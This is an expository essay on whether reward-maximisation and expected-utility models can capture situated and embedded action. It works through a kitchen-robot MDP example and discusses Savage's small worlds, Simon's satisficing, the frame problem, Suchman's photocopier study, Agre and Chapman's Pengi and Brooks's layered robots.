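# Can reward-maximisation models capture situated and embedded action?

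## The question and the models it concerns

A reward-maximisation model describes an agent as choosing its actions to maximise the expected sum of a numerical signal, the reward. The agent can be a person, an animal or a machine. The idea goes back to the decision theory of the 1940s and 1950s. Researchers now use these models to formulate problems in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn what to do from the rewards their actions bring.

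Critics say reward-maximisation models leave out two things. Skilled action is situated, which means it draws on the details of its circumstances. Every real agent is also embedded, or physically part of the world it acts on. In the models, the agent stands outside a world that somebody has already divided into states. How much this matters depends on what one wants from a model, and people who argue over whether a model "captures" an action often mean different things by the word.

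### Observations, actions and rewards

In the basic model, an agent receives an observation, picks an action, then receives a new observation and a reward, and the loop repeats. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, let these terms cover almost anything. An action may be the voltage on a motor or the decision to go to graduate school. The agent's policy is the rule that gives its action, or the probabilities of its actions, for each situation. Solving the problem means finding a policy with the highest expected total reward.

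The usual formal version is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. It has the Markov property, meaning that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. If a state leaves out relevant information about the past, the modeller can enlarge it, in the extreme case by making the whole history part of it. Defenders of the framework can therefore always reply to an objection about a missing factor by adding that factor to the state.

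Often the agent cannot see the state. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees a door but could be in many different places, each calling for a different action. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, covers such cases. The agent has to act on its history of observations and actions, or on a belief state, which summarises that history by giving the probability of each possible state. An agent that updates its belief state correctly can in principle act optimally, but Murphy calls the computation "wildly intractable".

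The model also includes a discount, a number γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the loop never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Discounting also makes the agent prefer earlier rewards. Murphy also interprets 1−γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step.

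### Expected utility, the older idea

Maximising expected reward is a special case of maximising expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how desirable an outcome is, and the expected utility of an option is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates how to measure utilities with lotteries. In its example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between going to Bangkok for certain and taking a lottery with a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam. If we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1, the utility of Bangkok is 0.75.

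John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that this works whenever someone's preferences among lotteries meet four conditions. The person can compare any two options. Their preferences never form a cycle. If one outcome ranks between two others, some gamble between the better and the worse is as good as the middle one. Whatever two lotteries have in common makes no difference to the choice between them. Anyone who meets these conditions can be represented as maximising expected utility, though the theorem does not require the traveller to calculate anything. Leonard Savage extended the result in 1954 to agents who must supply their own probabilities, within a simplified set of states and outcomes that he called a small world.

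The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as still the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists four main challenges to it: infinite value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. It does not list situated action or embedded agency. An MDP also assumes that the value of a whole course of events is the sum of the values earned at each step, which von Neumann and Morgenstern did not need to assume.

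### A kitchen robot

For example, a robot might have the single job of keeping a kitchen clean. The kitchen is either clean or dirty, and at each step the robot either wipes it or leaves it alone. The reward is 1 for a step that starts with the kitchen clean and 0 for a step that starts with it dirty, minus 0.2 if the robot wipes. Wiping always leaves the kitchen clean. A clean kitchen left alone becomes dirty half the time, and a dirty one left alone stays dirty. The discount factor is 0.9.

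The sensible policy would seem to be to wipe only when the kitchen is dirty. Write V(clean) for the expected discounted sum of rewards from a clean start, and V(dirty) for the sum from a dirty one. Each value equals the reward now plus 0.9 times the expected value of the next state:

V(clean) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.5 × V(clean) + 0.5 × V(dirty)]

V(dirty) = −0.2 + 0.9 × V(clean)

Equations of this form are called Bellman equations. Putting the second into the first gives V(clean) = 0.91 + 0.855 × V(clean), so V(clean) is 0.91/0.145, or about 6.28.

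Now let the robot wipe at every step. From a clean start it earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 each time and the kitchen never gets dirty, so V(clean) = 0.8 + 0.9 × V(clean), which makes V(clean) exactly 8. Only four policies avoid randomising, and one of them must be optimal:

| Policy | Value from clean | Value from dirty |
|---|---|---|
| Never wipe | 1.82 | 0 |
| Wipe only when dirty | 6.28 | 5.45 |
| Wipe only when clean | 8 | 0 |
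| Always wipe | 8 | 7 |

So the best robot, by this model, always wipes. Skipping a wipe in a clean kitchen saves 0.2, but half the time it leaves the kitchen dirty at the next step. That forfeits a reward of 1, which is worth 0.9 at the current step. The expected loss is therefore 0.45, more than twice the saving.

Even in the same kitchen, the best policy depends on the penalty for wiping and the discount, and nobody measured either. Wiping only when dirty would be best if the penalty were between 0.45 and about 1.64. With the original penalty, it would also be best for any discount between about 0.18 and 0.4, but below 0.18 the robot would do best never to wipe.

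### What the model left out

Few people would want a robot that wipes constantly, and the obvious explanation is that the model leaves too much out. Other people cook in the kitchen. They make it dirty around dinner and hardly at all overnight, and a robot that was always wiping would be in their way. The cloth also wears out. If wear adds 0.3 to the penalty for each wipe, the total penalty rises to 0.5 and wiping only when the kitchen is dirty becomes the better policy, worth about 5.34 from a clean start compared with 5 for constant wiping. Constant wiping would also drain the robot's battery, and the robot's body takes up floor space and may track in dirt.

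The example also let the robot see the state directly. Suppose instead that it relies on a camera that always recognises a clean kitchen but reports a dirty one as clean a fifth of the time, because it misses the grease. After leaving a clean kitchen alone for one step, the robot should give a 50% probability that it is still clean. If the camera then reports "clean", the probability rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. The problem is now a POMDP, and the robot must decide whether 83% is good enough.

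A defender can put all of this into the state. Sutton and Barto do this with a battery in their example of a robot that collects empty cans. The robot's state is just its charge level, high or low, and it loses 3 points whenever it runs flat and someone has to rescue it. In the kitchen, adding ten grades of cloth, ten levels of charge, the hour of the day and the presence or absence of a cook would turn two states into 9,600. A computer can easily handle that many, but someone has to notice that cloths wear out before the cloth can go into the model, and the mathematics provides no method for discovering this. Sutton and Barto concede that choosing how to represent states and actions is "at present more art than science".

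The body is a more awkward case. On their account, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, including a robot's motors, joints and sensors, and a person's muscles and skeleton. The model can therefore include the body, but only as part of the environment. The agent is whatever chooses the actions, and the standard MDP gives it no location, power consumption or way of breaking down.

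### Situated and embedded

The complaint about cooks and cloths is different from the complaint about the agent that chooses. The word "situated" comes from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, whose *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985) opens with two navigators. The European navigator charts a course in advance and relates every move to it. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with an objective, then steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the hull. He can point to his destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman argued that all human action, however much it is planned, is fundamentally like the Truk navigator's. She called the situation an "inexhaustibly rich resource", which people consult as they act instead of describing it beforehand.

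The term "embedded" comes from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head and never needs to think about himself. Emmy is smaller than her world and made of the same stuff, has no clearly defined input and output channels, and can reason about and alter herself.

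"Situated" describes how an action takes shape and "embedded" describes where the agent is, so an agent can be one without being the other. A robot arm that replays a recorded wiping motion with its sensors switched off is embedded in the kitchen, but its action is hardly situated. Alexei may improvise as freely as the Trukese navigator, but he remains outside his game.

The framework can answer the objection about situated action better than it may seem. A policy specifies what to do in each state, and events determine which states occur, so it differs from the European navigator's plan. A critic like Suchman can still object that somebody drew up the list of states in advance. Enlarging the list partly answers that objection, but it helps much less with Emmy, who would need a model of the world that included both herself and the model.

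### Three senses of "capture"

At its weakest, a reward-maximisation model only redescribes behaviour after the fact, by supplying a reward for which that behaviour was optimal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) includes a proof that any policy is optimal under some reward function. In the kitchen, a perverse robot might wipe the counter when it is clean and leave it alone when it is dirty. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for each of those choices and 0 for anything else, its policy has a value of 10 from either state, the highest possible. Since such a reward exists for every policy, we learn nothing about the robot by finding one. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) makes a related point about inferring rewards from behaviour. It treats an agent as a reward plus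 a planner that turns rewards into actions. For any observed policy and any reward, there is a planner that would produce that policy from that reward. The perverse robot might therefore have a reward for dirt and a planner that pursues it well, or a reward for cleanliness and a planner that pursues it badly.

Specifying a goal in advance is harder. A designer writes down the reward before the behaviour exists, and succeeds if maximising that reward produces what the designer wanted. Sutton's reward hypothesis, that a sum of rewards can express all goals and purposes, is a claim about this kind of specification. The kitchen model failed at it because its simple reward looked reasonable but was wrong.

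Skalse and colleagues show that a reward that omits some of what a person values can rank two policies in the opposite order to that person. Suppose a householder values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. The reward then ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the householder ranks them the other way round. A reward that counts both attic and bedroom causes no such reversal if the robot must either always clean a given room or never clean it. If the robot can randomise, reversals are possible again: cleaning the attic with probability 0.6 and doing nothing else scores 0.6 against 0 for always cleaning the kitchen, though the householder would score them 0.6 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when every randomised policy is available, a simplified reward can avoid all reversals only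 by ranking the policies exactly as the true reward does or by scoring them all equally.

In the most demanding sense, to capture behaviour is to explain it, by showing that the agent acts as it does because of maximisation, or to generate it, by building something that acts that way by maximising. Solving the Bellman equations requires accurate knowledge of how the environment works, enough computing power and a state with the Markov property. Sutton and Barto, who wrote the framework's textbook, regard all three as rarely available in practice. Backgammon meets the first and third conditions, but it has about 10²⁰ states, and the fastest computers when Sutton and Barto wrote would have needed thousands of years to solve it. Programs that play it well rely on approximations, so one can fairly ask whether the maximising or the approximating explains their play.

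Suchman had raised a similar doubt about plans and goals. To say that an action accords with a goal, Suchman wrote, "is just to say again that it is purposeful", which leaves open how the person carried out the action in those circumstances. *Reward is not enough* (2022) extends this doubt, arguing that reward maximisation has succeeded in a limited class of applications but does not explain intelligence. Decision theorists have a similar disagreement about preferences. Most philosophers among them regard a preference as a judgment that explains a choice, while the "revealed preference" view popular in economics treats it as a summary of the choices themselves.

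However, maximisation can explain an agent's behaviour even if the agent does no maximising. An engineer could solve the kitchen equations on paper, find that the answer is to wipe at every step, and build a machine with a motor, a cloth and no off switch. The calculation would explain why the machine never stops wiping, though the machine calculates nothing.

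## Decision theory and its small worlds, from 1954

Someone has to decide what goes into a model before it can be used to maximise anything. The American statistician Savage saw this difficulty from the start. His *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), first published in 1954, defines the world as whatever object the person is concerned about. A state is a description of that world that leaves out nothing relevant, and a consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state.

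Savage's example is a cook making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The two states, a good or a rotten egg, and the three acts give six consequences, ranging from a six-egg omelet to no omelet and five wasted eggs.

Savage considered two objections to this table and answered both by enlarging it. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, there are four states instead of two. If the cook must also decide what to eat when the omelet is ruined, "break into bowl" becomes several acts, including one in which the cook has toast instead. A defender of the kitchen robot enlarges the model in the same way, by adding the cloth and the battery to the robot's state.

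Taken to the limit, the move turns a whole life into one decision, in which the person considers every policy they could follow from now on, in every possible state of the world, and picks one. Savage summed up this attitude as "Look before you leap" and contrasted it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". He thought the first proverb "utterly ridiculous" if carried to extremes, since nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way, but he kept it as the subject of his theory. He argued that people who cross bridges when they come to them are confining their attention to a world small enough for them to look before they leap. He could give no criteria for choosing these small worlds and suspected that the choice was a matter of judgment and experience.

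Ignoring distinctions between states turns a larger world into a small one. If one egg in a dozen is brown, "the brown egg is rotten" completely describes a world that consists of only that egg, but it fits 2,048 different states of the whole dozen.

### A cook in the kitchen

In the two-state kitchen, the robot did best by wiping at every step. A three-state version splits "clean" according to whether someone is cooking. Nobody cooks in a dirty kitchen, and whenever the kitchen is clean there is a one-in-four chance that someone is cooking, whatever happened before. Wiping still reduces the reward by 0.2, and wiping while someone is cooking gets in their way and reduces it by another 0.6. Everything else is unchanged, including the even chance that a clean kitchen becomes dirty if the robot doesn't wipe it.

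Write C for the average value of a clean start, before the robot has looked to see whether anyone is there, and D for the value of a dirty start. If the robot wipes except when someone is cooking, then

C = 0.75 × [0.8 + 0.9 × C] + 0.25 × [1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × C + 0.5 × D)]

D = −0.2 + 0.9 × C

and C comes to about 7.44. Constant wiping is now worth 6.5 from a clean start, and wiping only when the kitchen is dirty is worth 6.28, as before. When someone is cooking, holding back saves the robot 0.8 and costs it about 0.42 in expected dirt. In an empty kitchen the expected loss is the same but the saving is only 0.2, so there the robot should still wipe.

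The two-state model would lead to the wrong policy even with perfect measurements. Someone who followed the robot around would find that wiping a clean kitchen loses an average of 0.35. With that figure, the model correctly values constant wiping at 6.5 and wiping only when dirty at 6.28, so constant wiping comes out ahead. The model does not include the policy worth 7.44, because a robot that registers only "clean" cannot treat two clean kitchens differently.

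### When a small world can be trusted

A person using a small world can also misjudge the acts it does contain. In Savage's example, Jones is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. In the small world, these are three sure enjoyments. But the convertible's fragility will be worth accepting only if Jones gets the long vacation he hopes for, somewhere warm. A consequence in the small world is thus an act with uncertain results in the larger "grand" world.

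Savage worked out when this does no harm. If f and f′ are any two consequences in the small world, and B is any event in it with a positive probability, the requirement is that

E(f − f′ | B) = E(f − f′)

where E stands for the expected value in the grand world. In words, the average difference in worth between two prizes has to be the same whichever small-world event occurs.

To illustrate what happens otherwise with invented numbers, suppose the convertible is worth 3 to Jones if he gets his vacation and 1 if he does not, winning nothing is worth 0, and he gives the vacation a 50% chance. One lottery ticket wins him the convertible if the vacation happens, and another wins it if the vacation falls through. An analyst who uses the convertible's average worth of 2 will value both tickets at 1. In the finer analysis, they are worth 1.5 and 0.5.

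Jones's choices could satisfy all seven of Savage's postulates without revealing the mistake. He would value the first ticket exactly as much as a ticket that gives him a 75% chance of winning the convertible on the spin of a wheel. An observer who knew only the small world would conclude that Jones thinks the vacation is 75% likely, when he thinks it is 50% likely. Savage called a small world like this a pseudo-microcosm and reserved "microcosm" for a small world whose probabilities agree with those of the grand world.

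The postulates don't guarantee that a small world is a microcosm. A draw of numbered tickets from a drum probably meets the condition, because the numbers have no bearing on the rest of an ordinary person's life. In other cases, checking would apparently require knowing the grand world, which small worlds were meant to avoid. Savage thought the risk of being fooled was remote but called the lack of a usable test "ground for caution". *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (1992) treats the risk as more serious. It shows that Savage's axioms make maximising expected utility optimal in small worlds only if lotteries in different small worlds are probabilistically independent. Without independence, the same axioms support other formulas, including one that weighs the average of a gamble against its spread. Someone who seems to break the rules in a small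 world may therefore be following them in a larger one.

### Simon's alternative

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, began with the organism that has to choose. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he observed that the classical theory has no room for "unanticipated consequences". The theory also requires calculations that nobody had shown people to perform. Simon proposed that people often sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones and take the first satisfactory option they find. A man selling his house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. If offers arrive one at a time, he never has to rank them all. Simon also estimated that a middle-game chess position has about 10²⁴ possible continuations over sixteen moves. By looking only for clearly won positions and checking the replies that might spoil them, he cut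 the lines to examine to fewer than 100.

Simon also noted that part of an agent's environment may lie "within the skin". A creature's top speed and ability to calculate limit what it can do, much as a wall would. The decision problem can therefore include the limits of the agent's body and mind as constraints, though the theorist still has to list them.

Simon's 1956 paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, turned to a creature's environment and modelled its search for food in a maze. Simon also made the model into a short story, which he reprinted in his autobiography, *Models of My Life*. Its hero, Hugo, lives in a castle of long rooms, each with four or five one-way exits. The doors are made of glass, so he can see several rooms ahead. When he gets hungry, he looks through each door in turn. If he sees food, he walks to it. If not, he picks a door, goes through and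 looks again. This takes him about three hours a day, and he has never come close to starving.

The mathematics of the 1956 paper shows why such a simple rule is enough. If every room has d exits and the creature can see v rooms ahead along every route, each move brings dᵛ new rooms into view. With four exits and five rooms of sight, that is 1,024 rooms. Even if only one room in a thousand contains food, the chance of seeing no food in five moves is about 0.6%. If the creature could see only one room ahead, the chance would be 98%. The rule works because of how far the creature can see and how the food is spread, and the creature doesn't need to know either. Simon compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors. Callebaut (2007), in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution*, uses this image against critics who consider only one of the two.

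Those critics have a standard reply, which Callebaut reports and rejects. They say that taking the first satisfactory option is just optimal search with the effort of thinking counted, so it changes the old theory only slightly. But working out the best moment to stop searching requires knowing how much effort more searching would take and what it would probably find. Simon pointed out that his procedure needs no explicit estimate of that effort. The reply is stronger if a designer does the calculation for the creature, though the designer then needs a model of the castle. Leaving the calculation to a designer is the idea behind bounded optimality, the search for the best program a given machine can run.

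A simple rule that suits one environment may fail in another. In the story, Hugo develops a taste for French bread and ripe olives, and his searches get longer. Gigerenzer (2022) argues that the right approach depends on what the chooser can know. Where the probabilities are known and the problem is tractable, optimisation sets the standard and settling for "good enough" can do worse. Where nobody can determine the best action, simple rules can outperform complex models. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* contrasts a manufacturer, who can safely say that no other design for a can uses less tin, with the designer of an aircraft's flight control system, who has no such assurance.

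### What counts as relevant

Savage could leave the choice of a small world to human judgment, but people writing programs that had to act by themselves needed another way to make it. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to express in logic what such a program would need to know. In one example, a person looks up a telephone number and then dials it. To prove that this plan works, they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With n actions and m facts that might change, a program may need as many as m × n such statements. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem.

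An MDP avoids the frame problem by specifying transition probabilities for every action in every complete state. Logicians later found more compact solutions. Raymond Reiter, for example, showed in 1991 how to write one rule for each fact that lists the actions that change it and leaves it unchanged under all others, though someone still has to choose the facts and list the actions.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that this work could never be finished. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he considered a person betting on a horse race. The horse's age, its past races and its jockey are obviously relevant. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just fought with the owner, and either fact could decide the race. An experienced bettor who hears of the allergy sees that it matters, without having put goldenrod on a list beforehand. A program that works from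 explicit rules needs a rule for relevance, but what is relevant depends on the context. To recognise the context, the program has to pick out the relevant facts, which requires a wider context, and so on until it reaches one that the programmer fixed in advance. Dreyfus believed that people avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and habits have already put them in a situation where some things matter and others do not.

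This is a good argument against programs built from explicit facts and rules, the kind Dreyfus had in mind, but it does not show that no machine can judge relevance. Language models now pick out the relevant fact in a great many everyday situations, without anyone having written a rule for it. Their success only partly answers Savage's difficulty, though, because a learned sense of relevance takes the place of the judgment and experience he relied on, and it does so before there are any states or acts for his theory to rank.

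### Possibilities nobody had thought of

The thesis *Rationality, decisions and large worlds* separates three kinds of uncertainty that do not fit Savage's small worlds. People may be unable to settle on a single probability for each event. They may not know what an act would lead to in a given state. Or their list of states may be incomplete. Savage's reply to the worry about the rotten egg deals with the second kind, as long as the cook can list the possible answers. More recent theories have concentrated on the other two.

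The economist Ken Binmore has pressed Savage's warning hardest. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), he complains that modern Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty by probabilities and update them on evidence, proceed as though the theory were right everywhere. In *Making decisions in large worlds*, he calls a world small if you can always look before you leap, and large if there are bridges you cannot cross before you come to them. In *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* (2016), he proposes giving each event a number that equals its probability if it has one and is otherwise derived from an upper and a lower bound. A robot could use this method if it could say only that the chance of a visit from the neighbour's dog was between 20% and 60%, but not if it had never considered dogs, because it would have no event to put bounds on.

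Theories of growing awareness deal directly with possibilities a person hadn't considered, such as the dog. Ordinary Bayesian updating redistributes probability among possibilities the agent already has, so it can reach the truth only if the truth is one of them, a condition known as realizability. Karni and Vierø's main requirement, in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), is that the relative likelihoods of the old possibilities stay the same when new ones are added. They also assume that the person's attitude to risk doesn't change. Suppose a householder blames a dirty floor on the cook with probability 0.75 and on the children with probability 0.25. Then someone mentions the dog. If the householder gives the dog a probability of 0.2, the cook drops to 0.6 and the children to 0.2, so the cook is still three times as likely as the children.

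This rule saves the householder from starting again from nothing, but it does not supply the 0.2 or the idea of the dog. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that even the ratios it keeps fixed can be wrong. In one of their cases, you see your partner go into your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests something you had not thought of, that they may be planning a surprise party for you. This should make an affair seem less likely compared with their simply being friends.

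A defender can answer that it depends on what "simply being friends" meant. Suppose you gave an affair a probability of 0.8 and an innocent visit 0.2, and you now give the party 0.5. Keeping the old four-to-one ratio leaves 0.4 for an affair and 0.1 for an innocent visit with no party. But friendship, with or without a party, now has a probability of 0.6, which is more than the affair. So the ratio holds if the old possibility excluded parties, but not if it included them. Somebody who had never thought of a party cannot have had a view about this, so the rule gives no answer until someone decides how to describe the old small world.

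Later work relaxes the theory in other ways. In a version by Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), a discovery can also rule out states that used to seem possible. Karni and Vierø (2016) let people expect discoveries they cannot yet imagine. Such a person assigns a probability to finding some unknown consequence and a utility to whatever it turns out to be. A robot built this way might sensibly, it seems, work more slowly in a strange kitchen or keep some charge in reserve. It would still need something outside the theory to determine that a kitchen with a person at the stove was worth distinguishing from an empty one.

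## The situated-action critique of planning, 1985 to 1993

Dreyfus had attacked artificial intelligence as a philosopher. In the 1980s, researchers in the field's own laboratories raised related objections. Suchman, whose thesis committee included Dreyfus, worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and the computer scientists Philip Agre, David Chapman and Rodney Brooks were at MIT. They objected to a theory of planning in which people and machines act by using an internal model of the world to work out a series of steps, then carrying them out. They were not writing about rewards, and much of their criticism of planning does not apply to reward-maximisation models.

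### Action as the execution of a plan

The classic statement of the planning theory is *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), by the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. They defined a plan as any hierarchical process that can control the order in which an organism performs a sequence of operations, and considered it essentially the same as a computer program. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, complained that they used the word so broadly that anything people do could count as a plan.

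In his part of *Execution-time Response* (1990), by Hammond, Agre and colleagues, Agre also found two different theories in the book. In one, an organism executes a whole plan, which explains why its behaviour is orderly but leaves it unable to adapt. In the other, the organism puts the plan together bit by bit as it goes along, so it can adapt, but the plan no longer explains the order.

Early planning programs worked out the whole plan before acting. STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971, started with a description of the world and a list of possible actions, each with the conditions it required and the changes it made. It searched for a sequence of actions that led to the goal, and a much simpler program then executed the sequence.

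In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) gave several reasons to doubt that planning programs could cope with everyday life. The search for a plan quickly becomes intractable, other people and events upset the plan, and a simple program for executing the plan needs every detail spelled out. That program must also match the names in the plan to real things. A plan to put block A on block B is useless until something determines which blocks those are.

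The usual remedy was to check for trouble and make a new plan when it came. Agre and Chapman compared this to "waiting for your car to hit something before bothering to change direction". Checking for trouble also does little to exploit good luck. An agent going to the kitchen for a pen will make a new plan if the kitchen door is closed, but if it only checks for trouble, it will walk past a pen on a desk just outside because nothing has gone wrong.

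### Trouble at the photocopier

Suchman's study grew out of complaints that a large Xerox photocopier was "too complicated". She spent about twenty hours watching people use it in offices and ended up as confused as they were. For her thesis, she studied the same machine after Xerox researchers had attached an "expert help system", a computer with a display meant to guide first-time users.

The system first displayed questions about what kind of original the user had and what copies they wanted. It used the answers to select a plan, then showed the instructions a few at a time. Sensors registered some of the user's actions, such as closing a cover. After each change, the system started from the last step and worked backwards until it found a condition that the copier did not yet meet, then showed the instruction for meeting it. This let it skip anything the user had already done.

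Suchman videotaped first-time users doing tasks that she knew gave people trouble, and did not intervene. She encouraged some to work in pairs, because two people using one machine have to tell each other what they think is going on. She arranged the transcripts in four columns. The first column held what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, and the second held the few actions it could detect. The third held what the machine did in response, and the fourth held the designer's reason for that response.

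In one recording, two people want two-sided copies of a bound document. The copier can make these only from loose sheets, so they must first copy the document page by page, using a large assembly called the Bound Document Aid. They follow the displayed instruction to raise the aid. The next instruction is to lay the document on the glass and slide the "document cover" to the left until it latches. The cover is a smaller part inside the aid, but they think the whole aid is the cover, so they shut the aid.

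The sensors detect that the aid is closed. Users can't copy a bound document with the aid closed, so the system returns to the instruction to raise it. The users see the display change and assume they have moved on to the next step. One reads out the part about sliding the cover firmly and concludes that they must have done it. The other objects that there was no sliding, "I just banged it down", but they carry on.

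The evidence that would have exposed the mistake is all in the left-hand column, where the users read the instruction aloud, point to the wrong part and wonder about the sliding. The machine's sensors detected only that the aid had been closed. Other users caught in the same loop protested that they had already followed the instruction, or waited for the copier to start by itself. One pair escaped by repeating every step, which led them to notice the real cover. Suchman argued that this kind of loop does not arise between people. Someone who repeats an instruction either wants the action done again or thinks it went wrong, and in the second case will usually rephrase the instruction.

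The system's method of checking backwards could also fail when users had done everything right. One pair had finished copying their bound document onto loose sheets and wanted to make the two-sided copies. The job description still read "bound", so the system again instructed them to raise the aid. One of them suggested lifting it and putting it down again: "Maybe it'll think we're done." Suchman noted that the trick would have worked if they had instead opened and closed the cover inside the aid.

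This machine was built on a plan, but it chose each instruction from its current state, as a policy does. It failed because its state lacked the Markov property. The same sensor readings and job description could result from different histories that required different instructions.

Suchman thought that vagueness suited ordinary plans, because the details of an action have to depend on circumstances that nobody can foresee. Designers of intelligent machines saw this vagueness as a fault and tried to fix it by filling in the details. In her view, people use plans as one resource among others, to orient themselves before they act and to account for what they did afterwards, but a plan does not determine the action.

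The recordings support the claim about machines better than the claim about people. They show that a system with access to a few switches could not identify what its users were doing, but they leave open whether more evidence would have solved the problem. A system that could hear and interpret the users' conversation, as language models now can, would have had most of what it needed. The users were novices struggling with deliberately chosen tasks, so the recordings cannot show how much an experienced operator relies on a plan. Suchman's general theory of action also draws on earlier studies of conversation and of how people follow instructions, as well as on the photocopier recordings.

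### A penguin, some bees and no plan

Agre and Chapman tried to show that a program could pursue goals in a fast-changing world without making a plan. Their program Pengi (1987) plays Pengo, a video game in which the player steers a penguin around a board full of ice cubes while bees chase it. A bee can kill the penguin by stinging it or kicking a cube into it, but the penguin can kill bees only by kicking cubes into them. The bees head roughly towards the penguin but change direction at random every few seconds, so a long plan soon goes out of date.

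Pengi's best tactic uses two cubes. Suppose no cube is lined up with a bee, but a cube on the left, if kicked to the right, would slide into another and stop directly above the bee. A planning program would produce four steps: go to the left of the first cube, kick it, go above it, and kick it again.

Pengi may make the same four moves without putting them in a list. Its visual system has markers it can place on the screen, like fingers on a map. One operation follows a line from a marker and puts another marker on the first thing in the way. Other operations check whether objects are lined up or whether a path is clear. Agre and Chapman called patterns of these operations visual routines, adapting an idea from the vision researcher Shimon Ullman. When the routines find the arrangement with two cubes, Pengi has the penguin go to the first one and kick it. That cube is now in line with the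 bee and nothing is between them, which is a reason to go behind the cube and kick it. Pengi would make this last kick even if the cube had been there from the start, whereas the planning program would make it because it had reached step four.

Pengi chooses its moves with a network of logic gates that has no memory. The network stores no model of the board, though the markers keep track of a few objects. Agre attributed this simplicity to deictic representation. A conventional program would give each bee a name, such as BEE-34, and would need a general rule about bees to apply to each one. Pengi's network instead deals with "the-bee-I-am-attacking" and "the-ice-cube-I-am-kicking". Different bees fill the first role at different times, and the same wiring handles all of them.

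The saving has a drawback, which Agre illustrated with an accident at a café. He put his coffee mug on his newspaper to stop the paper blowing away. When he later picked up the mug to take a sip, the paper started to blow away again. He had treated the mug both as the cup he was drinking from and as the paperweight on his newspaper, without registering that these were the same object.

Agre rated Pengi as a little better at the game than he was, and it won from time to time. This shows that sensible, goal-directed play in an unpredictable world does not require a plan. It is weaker evidence that agents can do without a world model, because Pengi always sees the whole board and never has to remember what is behind it. Agre and Chapman also did much of the work that a planner would do, by working out the common patterns of play themselves and wiring the network to suit them. In situations they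 had not provided for, Pengi did silly things.

### Directions to the subway

Agre and Chapman agreed that many activities require plans, and thought that playing a harder version of Pengo might be one of them. But they saw using a plan as more like following another person's directions than like running a program.

Their main example is a set of directions from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station about three blocks away. The directions were only thirty words long and left a lot out, but three people who did not know the area all found the station. The street they had to cross had no sign near the crossing, and "the hill" identified one street only to somebody standing at the right corner. The directions also did not mention a fence that the walkers had to get around. The walkers managed because they could use the streets to interpret the directions.

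Agre and Chapman also videotaped pairs of people playing arcade games together. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other might carry on to the next opening, or turn right first to shoot a monster, and both players still thought the instruction had been followed. A program that executed "turn left" at once would have walked into a wall.

These examples show how much a plan can leave out when its user is competent. They weaken the inference from "she had a plan" to "the plan explains what she did". The directions explain why the walkers turned left at the hill, but not how they got around the fence. Three people on one short walk cannot show that every plan works this way, and the steps for shutting down a reactor presumably leave less out.

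### Robots in layers

Brooks applied similar ideas to robots that moved around real offices. *Situated Action* (Vera and Simon, 1993) describes one of them. Its lowest layer of control kept it from hitting things. Sonar sensors mapped nearby objects every second, and the robot stopped if something lay dead ahead. The layer also treated each object as a repelling force and turned the robot in the direction of the combined force. A second layer made the robot wander, and a third made it explore. A higher layer could override a lower one, so the robot could head for a distant object while still avoiding obstacles. No layer had a complete picture of the office, and the robot did not keep information after acting on it.

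Brooks summed up his reason for this design in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) as "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot is better off looking again than relying on a stored record that may be wrong.

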